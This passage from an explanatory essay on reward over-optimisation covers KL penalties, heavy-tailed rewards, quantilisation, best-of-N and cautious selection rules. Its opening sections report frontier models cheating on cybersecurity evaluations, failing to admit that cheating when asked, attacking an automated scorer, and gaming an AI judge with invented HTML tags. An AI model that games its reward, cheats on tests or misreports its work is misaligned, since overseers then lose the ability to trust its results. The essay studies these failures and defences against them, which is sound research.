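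The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not find the same pattern. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI monitor searched records of cybersecurity tests for actions that were out of scope or broke the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. These differences could easily be due to chance. AISI concludes that training methods, including alignment training, strongly influence cheating, which would also explain why Gray Swan's rates vary so much by developer.

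A more capable agent is better at finding loopholes, but it also needs them less often because it can complete more tasks honestly. Its cheating rate on a fixed set of ordinary tasks could therefore fall even if it is just as willing to cheat when it can't succeed otherwise. The higher rates on Roth and colleagues' harder tasks fit this explanation. They also tested four of their five models, all but Gemini, on two other benchmarks. The models cheated 78% to 100% of the time on the one whose tasks no honest solution could pass, and at most 2% of the time on the other. The two benchmarks also offered different kinds of opportunity to cheat, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap. A single cheating rate can't describe a model, since GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted files and the least on the impossible tasks.

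During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on how much of it the evaluators detect. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. When it asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. If stronger models hide their cheating better, their measured rates will fall even if their behaviour doesn't improve. Roth and colleagues used file monitors to avoid this problem for the loopholes they planted, but nobody has yet published results from these monitors for the models at the top of Gray Swan's ranking.

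## Does keeping close to the original model prevent over-optimisation?

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is the KL penalty introduced earlier. With a penalty of strength λ, training maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL(new model, base model).

A reward model is trained on comparisons between ordinary answers, often the base model's own, so developers hope its scores are most reliable for answers the base model could plausibly give. The penalty for moving away from the base model also helps preserve that model's general abilities.

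### What the penalty does

For each prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where r(y) is the proxy reward of answer y and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can rewrite the objective as λ log Z − λ × KL(new model, solution). The second term is zero when the new model equals the solution, and otherwise it lowers the total. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, note that setting a cap on the KL divergence gives the same solutions, with each cap corresponding to some λ.

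The exponential also magnifies scoring errors. Overrating an answer by 3 points multiplies its weight relative to a correctly scored answer by e^(3/λ), which is about 20 at λ = 1, 400 at λ = 0.5 and 160,000 at λ = 0.25.

The earlier example shows the effect on quality. In it, an overrated output has a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and a true quality of −5. Suppose this output scores 6, while ordinary answers still follow the normal model.

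| λ | Share of bad outputs | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.08 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 12.9% | 2.52 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 74.9% | 5.50 | −3.24 |

A well-chosen penalty limits the damage, but you can't tell from the proxy reward that λ should be near 1.5. Even at that value, true quality is far below the 1.27 that best-of-45 reached in the same example. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the original model, while the penalty's exponential weighting has no such limit.

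### Is the penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping sooner. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. Because this widened the gap between the two, they used no penalty in their other experiments. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO, their training algorithm, also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the model. They didn't know why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

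Later experiments are more favourable to the penalty when the scorer is easy to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with and without the penalty. A learned reward model scored responses to general instructions (AlpacaFarm), and either an AI judge or a rule-based checker scored answers to GSM8K math problems. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are true accuracy.

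| Task and scorer | Model size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| GSM8K, rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
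| GSM8K, rule-based checker | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The AlpacaFarm results are the best evidence that the penalty does more than early stopping, because Ackermann and colleagues also used early stopping in the runs without a penalty. One weakness is that GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

The penalty helped most with the AI judge. Without the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% accuracy before training to 1.9%. Stopping sooner would probably have avoided some of that loss, since the smaller model's accuracy peaked early in a similar run. That model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With the rule-based checker, the penalty didn't help, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. In line with this, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo developers recently dropped the penalty for rule-based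 rewards, though Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

Staying close to the original model may not be the best way to get these gains. Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference point, so that the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model. On a summarisation task, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, i resets have the same solution as a single run with the penalty divided by i, because each round multiplies the model's probabilities by another factor of e^(r/λ), but no fixed penalty they tried matched the resets. They attribute the difference to the resets leading training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely change its reward. A method that favours such regions directly, without a KL penalty, beat the KL penalty in all seven settings in the table.

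A KL penalty can also be small even when a model stops producing many of the base model's outputs. If a model drops outputs that made up half of the base model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests penalties in the phase where over-optimisation appears, attributes the failure of standard penalties to models concentrating on a few kinds of output in this way. A very strong penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the model can follow a faulty score but doesn't correct the score.

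On summarisation and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO (which trains directly on preference pairs) gained much less reward than the exact solution does at the same KL, while best-of-N came close to it. Theorems about the exact solution may therefore not describe what training produces.

### A million points for 0.02 nats

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the proxy reward is trustworthy. Suppose a scorer gives 1,000,000 points to certain outputs that are no better than the rest, which score around 0. Their total probability under the base model is 10^−12. If training raises it to 0.001 and scales everything else down in proportion, then

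KL = 0.001 × log(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The average score rises by 1,000, but 99.9% of the model's behaviour is unchanged and true reward stays the same. For comparison, best-of-2 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the original model.

With λ = 1, the penalised objective would favour producing these outputs much more often, because producing them every time incurs a penalty of only 27.6 points and yields a reward of a million. The penalty weight λ would have to be about 36,000 to limit them to half of the model's outputs. At that value, an ordinary answer that scores two points higher than another gains only 0.006% in relative probability, so the model would learn almost nothing.

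Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

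In the proof, raising the total probability of outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t adds at least about c to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model, in nats, when this method adds at least 100 points.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the base probability is 1/t³ | KL if the base probability is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.75 | 99.7 |
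| 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 | 100.0 |

With a power-law tail, the more extreme the high-scoring outputs a model favours, the less it has to depart from the original model to raise its average score by a given amount. With an exponential tail, extreme outputs become rare fast enough to offset their higher scores, so favouring them doesn't reduce the departure needed.

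If true reward is light-tailed, a model with near-zero KL divergence from the base model must have almost the same average true reward. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no true gain "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem shows only that the search does not improve true reward, which is less severe than the name suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls useless over-optimisation "weak" and harmful over-optimisation "strong".

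The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated one case by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the" and training with PPO and an automatically adjusted KL penalty. The proxy reward passed a billion as the model filled its answers with "the". They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

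### When are light-tailed errors safe?

For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues give a reassuring result. If score = quality + error, both parts are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then the true reward of the exact solution grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Their printed proof is circular, because it assumes that true reward grows without limit. But the result follows from the exponential solution if the tails are thin enough for that solution to exist at every λ. Since

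e^((quality + error)/λ) = e^(quality/λ) × e^(error/λ),

independence means that the solution reweights quality exactly as it would with a perfect scorer. The errors use up KL but don't lower true quality.

This reassurance depends on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. The results about heavy tails and small KL do not need it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied what happens without it. If quality and error are jointly normal with mean zero, the average quality of answers scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

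m × (Var(quality) + Cov(quality, error)) / Var(score).

They assume that quality varies more than error, which makes this fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If quality has variance 1, error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so the highest-scoring answers are the worst on average. Light-tailed errors can therefore cause over-optimisation if the scorer tends to overrate bad answers by enough.

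It is also not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the very highest scores then go to mediocre answers that received large positive noise. As the score threshold for selection rises, the average quality of the selected answers tends to 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least noise to pass. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0, but either way average quality stops improving.

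Kwa and colleagues think Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed, because a reward model's error depends on the true reward. They also think OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

### What do real reward models' tails look like?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. They consider the Llama texts more relevant, because no one would start training from a model that writes random tokens.

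Sampling can't rule out the million-point example. An output with probability 10^−6 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16,000 samples, and one with probability 10^−12 has almost none. So Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely unlikely under Llama. A model that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats, roughly the same as for best-of-1.7-million sampling. This is direct evidence against the kind of exploit they searched for, one that raises the score substantially with little divergence, though the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

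Newer measurements mostly agree for ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common public reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavier tails, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This leaves best-of-N unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order, but changes what the KL-penalised objective favours. During KL-penalised training on the altered scores, the proxy reward kept increasing while ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

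*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 AlpacaFarm prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But the scores lie between 0 and 1, and "heavy" here means that many responses score close to the maximum. These results don't conflict with the others, which concern rare responses with enormous scores.

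A light tail measured on the base model's outputs may not stay light once training starts to exploit the scorer. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, by searching for token sequences with unusually high scores, whether or not they made sense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's ratings rose and then fell. Penalties that weigh large increases in probability more heavily, including a close relative of the chi-squared penalty, reduced both effects. The setup was artificial because the reward model scored responses without the prompts, and a tail can be heavier than normal without being heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

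Results for language reward models are also weak evidence about other sources of reward. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a trading agent's profits would remove its incentive to account for very large gains and losses. Test suites and most AI judges give scores within a fixed range, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary over-optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues' models, for example, learned to fool a judge that could give at most 5 points.

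## Can a more cautious selection rule prevent it?

Best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring candidate. Developers can instead apply a more cautious rule to the same candidates and scores, accepting a lower proxy reward so that a few badly overrated outputs can't determine the result.

### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more cautious selection rule, called quantilisation, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser ranks the base model's outputs by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 2.5%, a developer could draw 1,000 candidates and return one of the top 25 at random.

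This makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model. If some outputs do harm that the proxy doesn't measure, the expected harm can also rise by a factor of at most 1/q, because it is the sum of each output's probability times its harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the limits as 10 times the base model's harm for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. It also reports her proof that quantilisation is the best strategy that limits harm in this way.

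Best-of-N has the same limit, with N in place of 1/q, but achieves less proxy reward within that limit. The table uses the earlier example, in which 1 output in 1,000 has true quality −5 and scores higher than all the others.

| q | Share of bad outputs | Average true quality | Average true quality of best-of-N, N = 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| 2.5% | 4% | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.22 | 1.13 |
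| 0.2% | 50% | −1.31 | −0.67 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −5.00 | −2.32 |

The quantiliser does better at moderate settings and worse at extreme ones. Its main advantage is that pool size no longer matters. Choosing from the top 2,500 of 100,000 candidates gives the same average quality as choosing from the top 25 of 1,000. But someone still has to choose q, and the proxy scores don't show that 2.5% is about right.

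*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 1,000 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and 10 of them are corrupt, the average true reward is at least 0.89, even if the corrupt states are worthless. An agent that instead picked the state with the highest observed reward could land in a corrupt state and get no true reward.

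### When quantilisation loses its guarantee

The limit on harm assumes that the proxy's mistakes are all overestimates. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes this assumption. Carey treats true reward as the sum of the proxy and a hidden part, which is assumed to average at least −k over human demonstrations. These demonstrations play the role of the base model. If the hidden part is never above zero, a quantiliser's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. If the hidden part can be as high as c, this lower bound falls by a further c(1 − q)/q.

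The guarantee fails if c has no upper limit. The demonstrated actions might often do harm, offset by a few hugely beneficial ones that all lie outside the top q. The quantiliser would then still do the harm without the benefit that made up for it. If the hidden part has no upper limit but can't fall below some fixed level, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation, depending on the numbers. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

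Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The quantilisers learned from the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. They beat a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only at q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task in which the hidden part was never positive and the guarantee therefore applied. Carey suggests that errors in learning to imitate may have compromised the theoretical guarantees.

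MIRI adds that quantilisers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. At q = 10%, each action can become up to 10 times as likely as under the base distribution. These factors multiply over successive decisions, so a particular sequence of 20 actions can become up to 10^20 times as likely, and the limit on harm then gives almost no protection.

### Softening the choice

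Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). With two candidates whose scores differ by one point, the rule picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 0.5. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as λ grows, it approaches sampling from the base model.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the rule, proves that the results approach the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective as N increases with λ fixed. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and in general it can't shrink faster. Developers therefore get the effect of a KL penalty without any training, but they also get its weaknesses, so softening the choice doesn't by itself make a large N safe. In the example with the rare bad output, the exact solution at λ = 0.5 returns that output most of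 the time, and soft best-of-N does the same once N is large enough.

Soft best-of-N can still help if λ is well chosen. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with a proxy that ranked the top 5% of responses in reverse. With the best λ, soft best-of-N produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards.

### Why N is a poor safeguard

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on how well best-of-N can do with an imperfect scorer. They measure regret, the amount by which its average true reward falls short of that of some better policy, which they call the comparator. Their result depends on two quantities:

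- ε, the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs.
- C, the coverage coefficient, which measures how far the comparator must raise the probabilities of outputs. It is the average, over the comparator's outputs, of their probability under the comparator divided by their probability under the base model. If the base model is right 10% of the time and the comparator draws only from its correct answers, C is 10.

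For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out a constant factor,

regret ≤ C × log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term is the damage from scoring errors. Best-of-N makes each output at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the outputs it returns is at most Nε². The average error is therefore at most ε√N.

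Suppose a scorer is exact except on 1 output in 1,000, which it overrates by a full point. Then ε² = 0.001, and ε√N reaches 1 at N = 1,000, by which point the search has probably found one of the overrated outputs.

N therefore sets both how much the search can find and how strongly it can exploit the scorer. The best choice of N leaves a regret proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-N can't do better at any N. They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼ × ε√C, and that a different method achieves this rate up to a constant. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and takes C = 10, so it illustrates only the rates.

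| Scorer's error ε | Best N | Regret of best-of-N | Attainable regret, ε√C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 159 | 0.19 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 737 | 0.041 | 0.0032 |

Making the scorer ten times as accurate reduces the attainable regret tenfold, but best-of-N's regret less than fivefold.

The difference matters only when the comparator raises the probability of some outputs by a factor far above the average, C. If answers are either right or wrong and the comparator is the base model restricted to correct answers, it raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case. Much of the benefit of a more complicated rule should therefore appear on tasks with many grades of quality, such as writing or mathematical proofs.

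### What chi-squared divergence measures

The better method penalises chi-squared divergence instead of KL. For each output, let w be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base model. In the definition that Huang and colleagues use,

χ² = ½ × average of (w − 1)² over the base model's outputs.

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of w, but this depends on its square, so making a rare output common costs far more.

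The square is what makes it possible to limit the damage from scoring errors. Let Δ be the size of the scorer's error on an output. The new policy's average error is the base model's average of w × Δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

average error under the new policy ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of Δ²) = √(1 + 2χ²) × ε.

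The last step holds because w averages 1 over the base model's outputs, so the average of w² is 1 + 2χ². A policy with a small chi-squared divergence therefore can't gain much from the scorer's errors, whichever outputs they affect.

| Policy | KL in nats | χ² | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1.15ε |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 24.6 | 7.1ε |
| Quantiliser, q = 1% | 4.6 | 49.5 | 10ε |
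| Policy from the million-point example | 0.02 | 500,000 | 1,000ε |

The policy in the last row raised the total probability of the worthless million-point outputs from 10^−12 to 0.001, so w is a billion for those outputs. The average of w² is 10^−12 × 10^18, or a million, and χ² is half that. If the scorer is exact on all other outputs, its mean squared error is 10^−12 × (10^6)² = 1. The inequality then limits the average error to 1,000 points, which is exactly the average error under this policy.

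A KL penalty with λ = 1 would favour a model that produced these outputs almost every time, while a chi-squared penalty of the same strength would favour one that produced them about once in a million answers. Users would then hardly ever see such an output, although these outputs would still add a full point to the average proxy reward.

This protection requires the scorer's mean squared error on the base model's outputs to be finite. It is finite if the probability of an error larger than t falls like 1/t³, but if the probability falls only like 1/t², the mean squared error is infinite and the inequality gives no limit. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all rewards lie within a fixed range. Even then, ε applies only to the prompts and base model on which it was measured.

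### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

Huang and colleagues call their method InferenceTimePessimism. Its target is the policy that maximises

average proxy reward − β × χ²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each output's base probability by a weight,

w = max(0, (score − t)/β),

with the cut-off t chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs that score below the cut-off get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. Under a KL penalty the weight rises exponentially.

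The method approximates this policy without changing the model:

1. Draw N candidates from the base model and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off t at which the candidates' weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of N candidates in order. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could have, and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

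In theory, step 3 uses freshly drawn candidates. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the candidates from step 1 to save computation. When they compared different values of N, they also returned the best-of-N answer if step 3 accepted no candidate.

With five candidates and a highest possible score of 1, the weights have a cut-off of 0.467 when β = 0.2 and 0.775 when β = 0.05.

| Score | Weight, β = 0.2 | Chance of acceptance, β = 0.2 | Weight, β = 0.05 | Chance of acceptance, β = 0.05 |
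|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 62.5% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 2.67 | 100% | 4.5 | 100% |

At β = 0.04 or below, only the top candidate has any weight, and the method becomes best-of-5.

The straight line also keeps the computation manageable. With scores between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds 1/β + 1, which is 21 at β = 0.05. On the order of 1/β candidates are therefore enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The same procedure with a KL penalty of that strength could take around e^20, or 485 million, candidates.

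### Not getting worse is different from being good

For any β and a large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant,

regret ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The paper calls the method "scaling-monotonic" because the upper bound on its regret does not depend on the number of candidates, N. True reward can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees, as the paper notes in a footnote.

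A rule that always returned the model's first answer wouldn't get worse with N either. The quality of the result depends on β. The term βC is the regret from too much caution, and ε²/β is the regret from too little. The two are equal at β = ε/√C, where the regret reaches the attainable rate, ε√C. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.003 and all three terms add up to a regret of around 0.1. If β is ten times too large or too small, the total rises to about 0.35. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N has a regret of 0.19 on the same rough scale, so a badly tuned cautious rule can have a weaker guarantee than well-tuned best-of-N.

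Developers don't know ε or C, and both vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues argue that β is still easier to tune than N, because a developer can set N as high as the budget allows and adjust only β. In general, best-of-N can't reach the better rate even if the developer knows ε and C.

### Results on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and repeatedly drew subsets to compare the methods. The table shows results for GSM8K at N = 8,192, with a weak reward model (OASST, 1.4 billion parameters) and a much stronger one (ArmoRM, based on Llama-3-8B). The figures are percentage changes relative to the base model's accuracy, so a 5% gain would raise a base accuracy of 40% to 42%.

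| Base model | Weak scorer, best-of-N | Weak scorer, pessimism | Strong scorer, best-of-N | Strong scorer, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak scorer, best-of-8,192 made every model worse than its own first answer. Pessimism prevented this, but it can't add information that is missing from a poor scorer's scores, and the gains were small. For the two Phi models, they were within one standard error of zero.

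With the strong scorer, best-of-N did better in all four cases, although only the difference for Mistral is large compared with the standard errors. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem in detail and found that no wrong answer scored as high as the best correct ones under this scorer. On such a problem, a larger search only improves accuracy, and any caution in selection reduces it.

The results for the harder MATH problems were similar. With the weak scorer, Mistral's accuracy fell by 20.1% under best-of-N and rose by 10.3% under pessimism. On college-level mathematics and chemistry questions, the uncertainties were mostly too large to tell the methods apart. The same was true of a small test on 128 general-instruction prompts.

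These comparisons give pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β they tried but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well. They attribute this to the tasks having only right or wrong answers, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N will be close to optimal. Pessimism kept results from falling as N grew across a fairly wide range of β, but avoiding over-optimisation entirely usually required tuning.

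### Is average reward the right measure?

Block also co-wrote a reply. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that best-of-N's theoretical weakness comes partly from how the earlier paper measured error and success. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten changes ε but not its choice. The same scaling can change what InferenceTimePessimism does. With β still at 0.2, it would choose among the five candidates above as best-of-5 does. And since reward models learn from comparisons, the size of a difference in true reward may not mean much.

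They instead measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a new one sampled from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two base-model answers is better. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal and that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than the best available rule.

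Too large an N still causes over-optimisation, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N with a different penalty, the E_M divergence. It counts only the probability a policy gives an output beyond M times what the base model gave it. When this divergence is zero, no output has more than M times its base-model probability, which is the same limit a quantiliser with q = 1/M obeys. They prove that, with suitable tuning, their variant achieves the optimal win rate and its performance doesn't decay as N grows.

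Which result matters more depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. A win rate counts a slightly worse reply and a disastrous one as the same loss. That may be reasonable for chat responses that people compare side by side, but not for an agent that can delete files. Sriraman and Block also show that a scorer can have a small error on their measure even when the average true reward is far below the comparator's.

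A selection rule can also be too cautious. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) examines a stricter kind of pessimism, which gives each answer the lowest reward that any plausible reward function assigns it. This works in one of the paper's examples because one answer is good under every plausible reward function. In another example, no answer is, so two candidates both get zero and the rule can't return a good one.

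Hsu and colleagues therefore adjust how cautious the selection rule is for each prompt, rather than using one setting for all of them. Their Best-of-Tails method estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is, then uses a family of penalties to move between best-of-N and a more pessimistic rule. But it estimates the tail from proxy scores, which don't show whether a high-scoring answer is excellent or overrated.

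### Tuning with true rewards

HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses some true rewards to find the best setting. A developer collects a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, perhaps getting the true ones from a judge too expensive to use in every search. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles u and estimates the true reward r(u) at each percentile. For best-of-N, it then solves

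∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0,

which is the condition for average true reward to stop changing with N.

Suppose that true reward is r(u) = 2u − u^20, where u is a response's proxy ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. True reward then rises with the proxy ranking until about the 89th percentile and falls after that. Average true reward under best-of-N is 2N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 20), which is highest at N = 7.8, or 8 when rounded. It is 0.95 for a single draw, 1.49 at N = 8 and 1.15 at N = 100.

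This works because true reward has at most one turning point under the conditions discussed earlier. The solution could also be a minimum, as in the grokking pattern, so a developer should compare it with smaller and larger values of N.

HedgeTune can also tune λ in soft best-of-N, by finding the value at which percentile and true reward have zero covariance among the outputs the rule selects. If higher-ranked outputs are still better on average, λ should be lower, and if they are worse, it should be higher.

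Khalaf and colleagues also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which has only one number to tune. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. Averaging over the random N gives an output at percentile u the weight

(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u−1)).

This is close to the exponential weight of a KL penalty applied to percentiles. At the same average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats larger than the exact solution's. Best-of-Poisson needs about ten candidates on average to reach an average percentile of 90, while the theorem for soft best-of-N guarantees a comparable match to the exact solution with about 400.

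Working with percentiles also helps because a score of a million counts for no more than any other top score. But Best-of-Poisson can still over-optimise. In the experiment with the reversed top scores, its true reward rose and then fell as μ increased, much as the true reward of best-of-N did as N increased, and HedgeTune found the peak for both. With reward models trained on noisy preference labels, well-chosen settings again avoided the fall in true reward. In runs where the proxy disagreed with true reward throughout, the best option was the base model.

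Khalaf and colleagues had gold scores for all 12,600 responses to each prompt. Developers will usually have far fewer labels, and most labels on randomly chosen outputs provide little information about a large search. At N = 45, the factor 1 + N log u is positive only above the 97.8th percentile, which includes about 22 of 1,000 random outputs. If 1 output in 1,000 is bad but outscores all the good ones, a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs would contain no bad ones 37% of the time, and a larger N would then always look better. Labelling the top-scoring outputs is far more informative, because about ten of the top 50 from a set of 10,000 would be bad.

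## Do several reward models or judges protect better than one?

An answer that scores well because of one reward model's mistake may not score well with another. Developers can therefore score each candidate with several reward models or judges, called an ensemble, and search against the combined score. This helps more when the members make different mistakes.

### Ways to combine scores

The simplest combined score is the mean. The median limits the influence of any one extreme score, and the minimum keeps only the lowest. Another option is the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, usually a multiple of the scores' variance or standard deviation.

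Suppose five reward models score three answers, and the penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
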